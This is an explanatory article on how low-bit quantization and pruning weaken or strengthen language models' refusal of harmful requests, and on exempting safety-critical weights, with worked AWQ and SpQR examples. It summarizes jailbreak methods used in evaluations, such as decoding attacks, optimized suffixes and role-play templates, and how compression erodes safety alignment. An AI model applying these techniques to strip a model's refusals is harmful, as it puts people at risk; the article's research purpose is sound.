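# Exempting safety-critical weights from low-bit quantization and pruning

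## What do quantization and pruning change in a language model?

Exempting safety-critical weights is a proposed way to compress a language model without weakening its refusal of harmful requests. Quantization and pruning both compress a model by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example as a 4-bit integer instead of a 16-bit number. Pruning deletes some weights by setting them to zero. Either operation reduces the resources needed to run the model. Because the compressed model computes with different numbers, its behaviour also changes somewhat, and it may refuse harmful requests differently.

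### Weights, and where refusal comes from

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each matrix turns a list of numbers (the activations from the previous layer) into another list. Each row of the matrix produces one output, which is the sum of the inputs after each is multiplied by the weight in its column. Llama-2-7B-chat, a small Meta model used in many experiments on this subject, has 32 blocks of seven such matrices, which contain nearly all of its roughly seven billion weights.

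A newly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, in a stage called alignment. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods as instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to train it further. A simpler alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

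All of these adjust the model's existing weights, so there is no separate refusal module that a compression method could leave alone. Refusal also depends on general ability. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a user asks for five steps to commit a fraud, and a proper refusal requires the model to parse the request, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply. Some of the weights that matter for refusing probably matter for many other tasks too.

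### Why people compress models

Language models are quantized mainly to save memory. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs 54 GB of GPU memory. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) reports 14.1 GB for the 4-bit version. Quantization also makes models faster, because fetching weights from memory is often the bottleneck. The same paper reports that an Nvidia H100 running Llama 3 8B produces about 136 tokens (word fragments) per second at 16 bits and 212 at 4 bits.

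Savings of this size determine whether a model can run on a given machine. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with most of their weights stored at 4.25 bits each, which lets the larger one fit on a single 80 GB GPU and the smaller one run in 16 GB of memory. In November 2026, Tencent released quantized weights of its Hy4 flash model for desktop computers (TechNode, *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release*, 2026). Two months earlier, the model-hosting company Hugging Face had added efficient support for GGUF, a file format common in such releases, to its main software library. It said it wanted to let people load models sized for a laptop (Hugging Face, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*, 2026). *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) treats quantization as part of the default path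 for local models. People therefore often use the compressed copy, and a developer's safety tests on the 16-bit original may not carry over to it.

### Rounding four weights

Take four weights from one row of a matrix: 0.70, −0.26, 0.12 and −0.04. A 4-bit integer has 16 possible values, and the common symmetric scheme uses 15 of them, from −7 to 7. The recipe in Rakka and colleagues' survey starts with the scale, which is the distance between neighbouring levels. Divide the largest absolute weight by 7:

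scale = 0.70 / 7 = 0.10

Next, the software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores it. (A clamping step limits the integers to the range −7 to 7, but none here falls outside it.) When the model runs, the software multiplies each integer by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Rounding error |
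|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.26 | −2.6 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

The rounding error is the restored weight minus the original. Its size is at most half a step, which is 0.05 here. The largest weight is restored exactly because it set the scale, and the smallest is rounded to zero.

Because the four weights share a scale, one large weight makes the others less precise. If the 0.70 weight were 1.40, the scale would double to 0.20, and the weight 0.12 would be rounded to 0.20, an error of 0.08 instead of 0.02. Real schemes limit this by giving each fairly small group of weights, often 128, its own scale. Storing one 16-bit scale per 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

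### Pruning the same four

Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning deletes, so 50% sparsity means that two of the four must go. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, which are 0.12 and −0.04. The pruning mask records the decision with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight deleted:

weights: (0.70, −0.26, 0.12, −0.04)

mask: (1, 1, 0, 0)

result: (0.70, −0.26, 0, 0)

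The survivors keep their exact values, and each deleted weight changes by its full size. Quantization spreads smaller errors over nearly every weight.

The effect of these changes on the output depends on the inputs. Suppose the row receives the inputs 1, 1, 5 and 1. The original weights give 0.70 − 0.26 + 0.60 − 0.04 = 1.00, and the rounded weights give 0.90. The errors on the second and fourth weights cancel, so the shortfall comes entirely from the third weight, which had the smallest nonzero error in the table but a large input. The pruned weights give only 0.44. A rule that ranked weights by size times input would have kept the third weight and deleted the second, for a mask of (1, 0, 1, 0) and an output of 1.30, which is closer to 1.00 but still wrong. The size of the change to a weight is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and importance scores try to provide a better one.

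### Calibration data

A rule of that kind depends on the inputs a weight typically receives, which can only be found by running some text through the model. This text is called calibration data. Both pruning and quantization methods use it, usually in small amounts. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, to decide which weights to delete from models with billions of weights.

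Their results show how much the choice of calibration text can matter. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity without retraining it. Magnitude pruning, which needs no calibration data, left the model with less than 10% of its original scores on average. SparseGPT, which uses calibration data, did far better overall, but it preserved only 0.4% of the model's coding ability when calibrated on ordinary web text. Calibrating it on an equal mixture of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics preserved 52.3%. On two commonsense benchmarks, the models pruned with different calibration text scored within three points of one another, so testing only on those benchmarks would have missed the loss of coding ability.

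Xu and colleagues did not measure refusal, but the same reasoning applies to it. Web text contains few harmful requests followed by refusals, so importance scores computed from it will carry little information about which weights are important for refusal.

### Compressing after training, or during it

The procedures above all start from a finished model. For quantization, this is usually called post-training quantization. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the model trains, so that the model can learn weights that still work after rounding. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes this approach for a set of models meant for phones and laptops, the smallest of which takes up 1 GB in a mobile format. OpenAI also post-trained gpt-oss with the rounding in place. Rakka and colleagues nonetheless describe post-training quantization as the most widely used method, because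 retraining a model with billions of weights is often impractical.

When a model is trained during or after compression, the training text can also cause it to lose refusals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, quantized Llama-2-7B-chat to 4 bits with AQLM, a method that includes some fine-tuning. The compressed model complied with 18.5% of harmful test requests when the fine-tuning text was ten harmless conversations, and with 77.4% when it was ten harmful instructions with harmful answers. Both runs used the same bit-width and method, so the difference comes from the data. An experiment on protecting weights from rounding therefore has to separate the effect of rounding from that of the training text.

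### How researchers measure refusal

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A lower ASR means a safer model. The term is used even when the "attack" is a plain request. Wei and colleagues tested on 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, so each request the model answered raised the ASR by one percentage point.

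The simplest way to identify refusals is a keyword search. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked the stock phrases of a refusal, but gibberish also lacks those phrases, and compression can produce gibberish. Trained classifiers can make the same mistake. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, used two classifiers, each on a different benchmark, and both gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% for a version of Gemma-7B quantized to 8 bits. The model was producing invalid or irrelevant text rather than complying with harmful requests, and they dropped it from the later analysis. For a third benchmark, they had a Gemini model label the answers, with an extra category for nonsense.

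Language models are now commonly used as judges, but they do not fully agree with one another. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers that a smaller Gemma model had already judged, and the two agreed on 89.9%. His main findings held with both judges because they were based on refusal rates falling by 11 points or more. A difference of one or two points between papers that used different judges is much less reliable.

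A well-aligned model refuses almost all plainly worded harmful requests, so these tests can reveal little damage. Researchers therefore also try attacks, such as changing the sampling settings. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely; top-k restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top-p to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. A decoding attack varies these settings to get a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, left out the system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation) and the usual chat formatting, and drew five answers per request. They counted the attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. Repetition alone raises the success rate. If each answer independently had a 10%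 chance of being harmful, an attack with five draws would succeed 41% of the time.

The other kind of pressure is adversarial text, such as a suffix that an optimization procedure has tuned to make models comply. These strings are often meaningless to a reader. Finding them takes a lot of compute, so Wei and colleagues computed several in advance and reused the three that worked best. A suffix tuned on one version of a model may fail on a modified version for reasons unrelated to safety, which makes this test harder to interpret after compression.

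The choice of test can change a model's measured safety more than compression does. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the full-precision Llama-2-7B-chat had an ASR of 0.3% on plain requests and between 18.2% and 29.8% under varied sampling settings. For a 4-bit version made with AWQ, a popular quantization method, they report 42.4% under a decoding attack. Comparing that figure with 0.3% would overstate the harm from quantization, because the full-precision model scored 25.1% under the same setting. The fair estimate is still a large increase, of about 17 percentage points.

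ASR also doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, typically ones with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes earlier findings that compression can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse as well as weaken it. A lower ASR after an intervention is therefore an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests and maintains its utility, which is its performance on ordinary tasks.

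### The proposal

The remedy first uses refusal data (harmful requests paired with refusals) to give every weight an importance score, which estimates how much refusal would change if that weight changed. It then exempts the highest-scoring weights, either by keeping them in 16-bit while quantizing the rest to 4-bit, or by preventing the pruning mask from deleting them.

Chen and colleagues tried keeping safety-critical weights at 16 bits in one experiment. Al Hakim and colleagues built their method, Critical Weight Protection, around the same idea and used fairness data as well as refusal data. Two earlier quantization methods, AWQ and SpQR, similarly give special treatment to the weights that matter most for general accuracy.

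Percentages of neurons in Wei and colleagues' paper and Kadadekar's are not comparable, because the two papers define "neuron" differently. Wei and colleagues call a single entry of a weight matrix a neuron, so when they report that safety-critical neurons make up about 3% of the model, they mean 3% of the individual weights. Kadadekar uses the word in its usual sense, for a unit that computes one output from a whole row of weights. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, such a neuron has 4,096 weights.

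## Does compression weaken refusal by damaging particular weights?

Compression often makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but the measured drop in refusal rate ranges from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points. Exempting particular weights makes sense only if the drop also comes from errors in a fairly small set of weights, and there is much less evidence for that.

### Large losses in one survey

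Chen and colleagues tested four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AWQ involves no training and AQLM only some. LLM-QAT applies quantization-aware training to all the weights, and QLoRA trains small extra matrices on top of the quantized weights. For Llama-2, with harmless conversations as the training text, they report these attack success rates:

| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
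|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

The full-precision model complied with 0.3% of requests. Every method made it less safe, and safety fell further with fewer bits. Gemma started at 9.2%, and the three methods that involve training raised this to between 20.7% and 39.4% at 4 bits.

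AQLM raised the ASR by about 17 points at 8 bits and by only another 1.4 at 4 bits. If rounding did most of the damage, the 8-bit models should be nearly as safe as the original. An 8-bit integer has 127 positive levels where a 4-bit integer has 7, so its rounding errors are about 18 times smaller. For AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, the training they involve is a likelier cause, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal.

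AWQ gives a cleaner test of rounding. Chen and colleagues compared AWQ models with their full-precision versions under six sampling settings. At 4 bits, the attack success rate rose by 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama-2 (11.8 on average) and by an average of 6.2 points for Gemma. At 8 bits, the average increases were still 10.0 points for Llama-2 and 6.0 for Gemma. Errors in individual weights explain this pattern poorly, because the much smaller errors at 8 bits did almost as much harm. However, other studies have found much smaller effects on refusal at 8 bits.

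### Small losses in another

Al Hakim and colleagues tested five methods that need no training. AWQ and GPTQ store the weights as 4-bit integers, while FP8, LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant use 8 bits for both weights and activations. Each cell of the table shows the change in ASR, in percentage points, on two English sets of harmful requests, first Do-Not-Answer and then HEx-PHI.

| Method | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
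|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | +2.3 / 0.0 | +0.5 / 0.0 | +0.3 / −0.3 |
| LLM.int8() | +2.2 / +0.3 | −0.5 / −1.0 | +0.1 / 0.0 |
| SmoothQuant | invalid output | +0.2 / +0.7 | +0.4 / +2.7 |
| GPTQ | +2.9 / −0.7 | +0.6 / +1.3 | +0.2 / +2.3 |
| AWQ | +2.6 / −0.7 | −0.1 / −0.7 | +0.4 / +1.3 |

On Do-Not-Answer, 12 of the 14 usable combinations became less safe, but none by more than 2.9 points. On HEx-PHI, six became less safe, five became safer and three did not change. The HEx-PHI rates move in steps of a third of a point, which implies 300 requests, so even the largest increase is only eight more harmful answers. On the English part of a third benchmark, MultiJail, the largest drop in safe answers was 4.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ. The paper concludes that quantization generally compromises safety, but its evidence is mostly larger losses in other languages.

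The same GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, where its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. A model can evidently lose the ability to answer such questions and still refuse harmful requests almost as often as before.

### Why the two papers disagree

The choice of models accounts for much of the gap. The two papers are only a few points apart on Gemma-7B-Instruct with 4-bit AWQ, which both tested. Chen and colleagues found increases of 5.7 to 7.5 points, and Al Hakim and colleagues found changes of +2.6 and −0.7. Chen and colleagues' largest increases from AWQ were on Llama-2-7B-chat, which Al Hakim and colleagues did not test.

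Differences in sampling probably explain part of what remains. For their decoding attack, Chen and colleagues describe generating 49 answers to each request under different settings and having GPT-4 select the highest-scoring one, whereas Al Hakim and colleagues averaged their Do-Not-Answer results over three random seeds. Suppose quantization doubles the chance that any single answer is harmful, from 0.5% to 1%. An average over single answers rises by only half a percentage point, but an attacker who can generate 49 independent answers and needs just one to be harmful succeeds 39% of the time instead of 22%.

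Chen and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models with a system prompt telling them to always follow the user's instructions, which makes refusal less likely from the start.

The studies also used different judges, but this seems to matter less here. When Chen and colleagues rescored their 4-bit AWQ answers with the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognize harmful answers, the ASR fell only from 42.4% to 41.5%. Al Hakim and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier on HEx-PHI.

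The choice of judge had a larger effect in *Jagged Robustness*, an audit of Qwen3-4B by Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026). With one judge, the model complied with 14.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits and 19.0% after plain 4-bit rounding. With another judge and a slightly different selection of requests from the same benchmark, compliance rose from 35.9% to 44.1%, an increase almost twice as large in percentage points.

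The audit also shows that incoherent answers can inflate the apparent damage. Plain 4-bit rounding raised the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also raised the share of answers with heavy repetition from 3.1% to 42.0%, so many of the additional "compliant" answers may have been useless. With AWQ, compliance rose by only 3.6 points.

### Lost refusals that quality scores miss

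Kadadekar tested whether developers can skip safety tests when a compressed model still performs well on ordinary tasks. The study covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with one to seven billion parameters. One quality measure was BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar classed a compressed model as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals fell by at least 10.

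Nine of the 51 combinations met this definition, and a tenth nearly did. The largest loss was in Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, where refusal fell by 68.2 points while BERTScore rose by 8.5. The AWQ version of the same model lost 61.8 points. Larger models lost less, with drops of 21 to 23 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 12 to 16 for Mistral-7B. No quality measure consistently tracked safety across all the models. In each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures that Kadadekar compared, the two rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

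Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models were hidden dangers. Two more, both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them. The last two, both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, appear to be the only ones that passed. This fits Al Hakim and colleagues' results, in which AWQ and GPTQ also did little harm to Qwen-2.5-7B in English.

The number of bits does not explain these results. Kadadekar also tested the GGUF formats common on personal computers. From 8 bits down to Q4_K_M, a roughly 4-bit format, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, according to his model judge. The largest change was 8.2 points at about 3 bits and 16.4 at about 2 bits. With AWQ, a 4-bit method, the largest change was 56.8 points.

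Differences in software, rather than rounding, may explain part of that contrast. Kadadekar ran the GGUF models in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ models in others, and programs can differ in how they format a conversation before passing it to the model. One model's quality score rose by 8 points after rounding, which is odd, and a difference in formatting could explain both that rise and some of the lost refusals. The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. For one version of Mistral-7B, a keyword search and the model judge gave rates 65 points apart.

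### Pruning has raised refusal as well as lowered it

Hasan, Rugina and Wang reported in *Pruning for Protection* (2024) that moderate pruning made some models safer. They used Wanda, a method that deletes the weights with the smallest product of size and typical input, and pruned only the attention layers (the parts that combine information from different positions in the text). They then inserted 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates, prompts designed to get around refusal through role-play, for example.

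Llama-2-7B-chat refused more of these prompts as the sparsity of its attention layers rose to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5%. At 30% sparsity, it refused fewer than the unpruned model. Vicuna 1.3 improved less than Llama-2, and Mistral Instruct hardly changed. Pruning all the layers of Llama-2, or only the layers outside attention, worked less well. The attention matrices hold about a third of the weights in Llama-2's blocks, so the best result came from removing only about 7% of the blocks' total weights.

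The gain was much smaller on other tests. When Hasan and colleagues put AdvBench requests into the same templates, the unpruned model refused 5,699 of 5,720 and the model at 20% sparsity refused 5,706. They also tried optimized suffixes on ten requests. The attack succeeded four times on the unpruned model, and five, four, zero and four times at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. They treat the zero at 30% as a significant improvement (p = 0.03), but chance is a plausible explanation because they made four comparisons and the attack succeeded four times again at 40%.

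Later results on a newer model do not show the same benefit. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) gives a jailbreak success rate of 7.7% for the unpruned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At 20% sparsity, three pruning methods produced rates between 8.0% and 9.3%. SparseGPT raised the rate to 17.3% at 50% sparsity, and to 25.0% when it had to remove two of every four weights, a pattern that some hardware can run faster. Magnitude pruning at 50% lowered the rate to 5.7%, but that model scored zero on coding and mathematics, so it was probably too damaged to give useful harmful answers.

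The choice of weights can matter more than the number deleted. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method for removing weights that contribute to unsafe answers, which raised refusals on one benchmark from 55.7% to 93.2%. Conversely, *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites work in which pruning a small number of safety-critical neurons substantially undermined refusal.

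### Are a few weights to blame?

The pruning results make it plausible that refusal depends heavily on some weights, but they do not show how quantization weakens it. If deleting a small set of weights destroys refusal, then refusal depends on those weights. But quantization rounds nearly every weight, changing each one slightly, and many small errors in the other weights could add up to the same loss of refusal.

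Kadadekar looked for a more direct link by selecting, in each layer he examined, the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In the AWQ and GPTQ models, these neurons had on average 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a difference far too large to be chance. On its face, this supports the case for exempting weights.

However, the ratio was no higher in the models that had lost refusals than in those that had not (p = 0.979). If the extra error caused the loss, models that lost more refusals should have had more of it. With only 11 quantized models, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The extra error might also be unrelated to refusal, since neurons with larger weights or stronger activity would tend to have larger errors whatever their role.

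Kadadekar's other internal measurements did not separate dangerous models from safe ones either. One measured the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations that distinguishes requests it refuses from requests it answers. This direction was almost unchanged in every quantized model (cosine similarity above 0.97), including those that had lost most of their refusals. *Silent Alarm* describes a possible explanation, that a model can still recognize a request as dangerous but answer it anyway. Different weights may therefore matter for recognizing danger and for refusing, and a score based on one set could miss damage to the other.

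The largest errors are also not always the most harmful. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that extra precision should go to the parts of a model whose errors later computation amplifies, even if other parts have larger errors. In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) quantized nine models to 4 bits, then restored one layer at a time to 8 bits and measured how much accuracy returned. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the three layers that helped most recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Those layers had some of the smallest errors in the model, so a method that protected the layers with the largest errors would have missed them.

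Qwen3-8B was also the exception in that the other eight models needed roughly half their layers restored to recover 75% of the lost accuracy. In every model where Hu and Ramachandran could compare the two, giving smaller groups of weights their own scale throughout the model recovered more accuracy than using the same storage to restore the best layers. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) likewise found that the location of the damage depends on the model. Quantizing layers one after another from the start caused accuracy to drop sharply within the first few layers in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but to decline smoothly in Qwen3 and Gemma 2. Both papers measured accuracy rather than refusal, which may be more concentrated. Hu and Ramachandran also restored whole layers, so a few important weights scattered across many layers would have looked like diffuse damage.

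Refusal can collapse even when the weights are intact. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests quantizing only the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. At 2 bits, Gemma-2-9B's refusals on 320 harmful requests fell from 72.8% to 13.4%. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals rose from 65.3% to 76.6%. Errors in activations alone can therefore make a model stop refusing, and weight quantization also introduces such errors, from every layer at once.

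A direct test would round only the safety-critical weights, leave the rest in 16-bit, and check whether refusal falls as far as it does when every weight is rounded. The reverse test would keep the safety-critical weights in 16-bit and round the rest. It would need a control that keeps the same number of randomly chosen weights in 16-bit, because keeping any weights in 16-bit reduces the total error. Chen et al. and Al Hakim et al. both found that refusal improved when they kept high-scoring weights in 16-bit, but this supports the premise only to the extent that keeping those weights improves refusal more than keeping a random selection of the same size.

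## How do AWQ and SpQR protect the weights that matter most for accuracy?

AWQ and SpQR are both designed to limit rounding error in salient weights, the small share of weights whose rounding most harms a model's general accuracy. SpQR keeps these weights in 16-bit. An early experiment behind AWQ did the same, but the final method rounds every weight and rescales the salient ones to reduce their error. The safety proposal borrows the idea of protecting a small set of weights but ranks the weights differently.

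### Choosing 1% of the channels

In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested how much accuracy a model regains when a few channels are left unrounded. A channel here is one column of a weight matrix, so all of its weights multiply the same input. They rounded models from Meta's OPT family to 3 bits but kept a small share of the channels in 16-bit. They chose those channels by the average size of their inputs (the activations), by the size of their weights, or at random.

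Their measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. With 1% of channels in 16-bit, the results were:

| Model | All 16-bit | All 3-bit | 1% kept: largest inputs | 1% kept: largest weights | 1% kept: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
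| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

For OPT-6.7B, exempting the channels with the largest inputs from quantization prevented about 96% of the increase in perplexity, while exempting the same number of random channels prevented none of it. Exempting even 0.1% of channels, chosen by input size, lowered perplexity to 11.58, and exempting 3% lowered it only slightly further, to 11.36.

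Input size works well for choosing which weights to protect because the output error from each weight is its rounding error times its input. Weights that share a scale have rounding errors of roughly similar size, but some inputs are far larger than others, as the third weight's was in the earlier four-weight example.

The gains are this large partly because plain 3-bit rounding leaves these models nearly unusable. There is less accuracy to recover after plain 4-bit rounding, which raises the perplexity of LLaMA-7B, for example, only from 5.68 to 6.43.

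### Why AWQ rescales instead

A matrix with some columns in 16-bit and the rest in 3-bit or 4-bit is awkward to run because the software has to handle two number formats in one multiplication. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for a way to get the same benefit with a single format.

AWQ multiplies a salient weight column by a factor *s* greater than 1 before rounding it, and divides the matching input by *s*. Without rounding, the output would stay the same, because (*s* × *w*) × (*x* / *s*) = *w* × *x*. The division adds no computation when the model runs, because the software can merge it into the preceding operation.

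With rounding, the two versions differ. Let Δ be the distance between neighbouring levels, and let *r* be the gap between *w*/Δ and the nearest integer. The error in the output is then

error without scaling = Δ × *r* × *x*

After scaling, the group may have a new step Δ′, and the weight has a new gap *r*′:

error with scaling = Δ′ × *r*′ × *x* / *s*

The gap can be anything from 0 to 0.5 in size and averages about 0.25, whether or not the weight has been scaled. On average, then, scaling multiplies the error by

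(Δ′ / Δ) × (1 / *s*)

The largest weight in a group sets the quantization step, so as long as the scaled weight does not become the largest, Δ′ equals Δ and the average error falls by a factor of *s*. The product *w* × *x* is unchanged, so the relative error falls by the same factor.

The earlier row has weights 0.70, −0.26, 0.12 and −0.04, inputs 1, 1, 5 and 1, and a step of 0.10. Its exact output is 1.00, and plain rounding gives 0.90. Multiplying the third weight by 4 makes it 0.48, which rounds to 0.50. Dividing by 4 then gives 0.125, instead of the 0.10 from plain rounding, and the output becomes 1.025. A factor of 2 would not have helped, because 0.24 rounds to 0.20, and dividing that by 2 gives 0.10 again. The derivation holds for averages over many weights, not for each one.

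A factor of 10 is too large. The third weight becomes 1.20, now the largest in the group, so the step grows from 0.10 to 0.17. The third weight is quantized exactly, but the error on the second weight doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, and the output is 0.94.

Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off on OPT-6.7B at 3 bits by scaling the 1% of channels with the largest inputs:

| Factor *s* | Groups whose step changed | Average error on salient channels, relative to no scaling | Perplexity |
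|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 23.54 |
| 1.25 | 2.8% | 0.80 | 12.87 |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 0.68 | 12.48 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 0.52 | 11.92 |
| 4 | 21.2% | 0.30 | 12.36 |

In AWQ, scaling the salient channels by a factor of 4 reduced their quantization error the most, but it also increased the quantization step size for a fifth of the groups, and perplexity was worse than with a factor of 2.

The final AWQ method gives each column its own scaling factor, equal to the average size of the column's input, raised to a power α between 0 and 1. For each layer, it tries a range of α values and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least on the calibration text. This gave OPT-6.7B a perplexity of 11.39, the same as keeping 1% of its channels in 16-bit.

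In practice, AWQ therefore keeps none of the weights it quantizes in 16-bit. *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes AutoAWQ, a library that implements the method, as scaling the salient channels and then rounding all the weights uniformly to a low bit-width. Other papers are less clear about this. The SpQR paper describes AWQ as skipping quantization for the channels with the largest activations, and *WINDQuant* (2026) cites AWQ for a scheme that stores the top 2–3% of weights at 8 bits and the rest at other widths. The AWQ models that lost most of their refusals in Kadadekar's study, discussed in the previous section, had no exempted weights, so their failure is not evidence against exemption.

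### How SpQR picks individual weights

SpQR does keep weights in 16-bit, and it picks them one at a time. Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2024), in *SpQR*, start from the fact that other weights can partly make up for a rounding error. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, rounding one weight up does little harm when the other can go down. They define a weight's sensitivity as the squared error that remains in the layer's output after the weight has been rounded and all the other weights have adjusted as well as they can. This has an exact solution:

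*s*ᵢⱼ = (*w*ᵢⱼ − quant(*w*ᵢⱼ))² / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight in row *i* and column *j*, and quant(*w*ᵢⱼ) is its rounded value. X holds the inputs that the layer receives on the calibration text, so XXᵀ records how large each input is and how the inputs vary together. The denominator is the diagonal entry of its inverse for input *j*. (The published formula has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, which does not affect the ranking.)

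When the inputs are uncorrelated, the sensitivity formula reduces to the squared rounding error times the sum of the squared inputs. With two inputs of equal size and a correlation of 0.9, the sensitivity is only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of that value, because adjusting the other weight can offset the rest of the error.

Dettmers and colleagues mapped weight sensitivity in LLaMA-65B. Many of the most sensitive weights lay in particular rows, columns or attention heads, while others were scattered. In some cases, 1% of the weights caused more than 75% of the total error. They therefore single out individual weights, which they call outliers. In their tests, keeping individual weights in 16-bit reduced perplexity much faster than keeping whole rows, even after allowing for the extra storage that scattered weights need.

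SpQR works through each weight matrix in small groups. For each weight, it calculates how much the group's error would fall if that weight were left out of the rounding. If the reduction exceeds a threshold, usually set so that outliers make up 0.3% to 1% of the model, the weight becomes an outlier. SpQR then sets the group's scale from the remaining weights and rounds them to 3 or 4 bits. Like GPTQ, the quantization method it builds on, SpQR adjusts the weights it has not yet reached to compensate for the errors so far.

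The outliers go into a separate list, row by row. Each entry holds a 16-bit value and the number of columns since the previous outlier, which usually fits in 8 bits. If the gap is more than 255 columns, the software inserts a dummy outlier with the value zero. When the model runs, it multiplies the inputs by the low-bit matrix and by the listed outliers, and adds the two results.

At about 4.1 bits per weight, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.79 with SpQR and 5.87 with AWQ, against 5.68 for the 16-bit model. On this measure, storing outliers separately is only slightly better than rescaling columns. The outliers also account for only part of SpQR's results. On LLaMA-65B, a version with small groups but without separately stored outliers reached 3.74 at 3.63 bits, better than GPTQ's 3.83 at 4 bits. The full method, with outliers and even smaller groups, reached 3.68 at 3.90 bits.

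### Protecting a weight's neighbours

Taking a weight out of its group can help even if its own rounding error is zero. In the four-weight example, the 0.70 has no rounding error, but it sets the step for the other three weights. If it is stored separately, the largest remaining weight is 0.26, so the step shrinks from 0.10 to 0.037 and the output improves from 0.90 to 0.96.

*LLM-MQ*, a 2023 workshop paper by Li, Ning and colleagues, keeps the largest 0.5% of the weights in each layer in 16-bit and rounds the rest to 2 bits, which leaves only four levels. This gave LLaMA-2-13B a perplexity of 12.17, compared with 7.89 for the 16-bit model. Plain 2-bit rounding gave 1,056, and AWQ gave about five million.

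Lin and colleagues found that choosing weights by size was almost useless, which seems to contradict this result, but their test was different. They kept whole columns at high precision and quantized the rest to 3 bits, whereas Li and colleagues removed the individual weights that stretch the scale, at a bit width where a stretched scale ruins accuracy. The same effect could mislead a safety experiment. If the weights that score highest for refusal also tend to be large, storing them in 16-bit may improve refusal only because their neighbours are then rounded more precisely. A control group of random weights would reveal this only if those weights were equally large.

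### How a refusal weight can rank low

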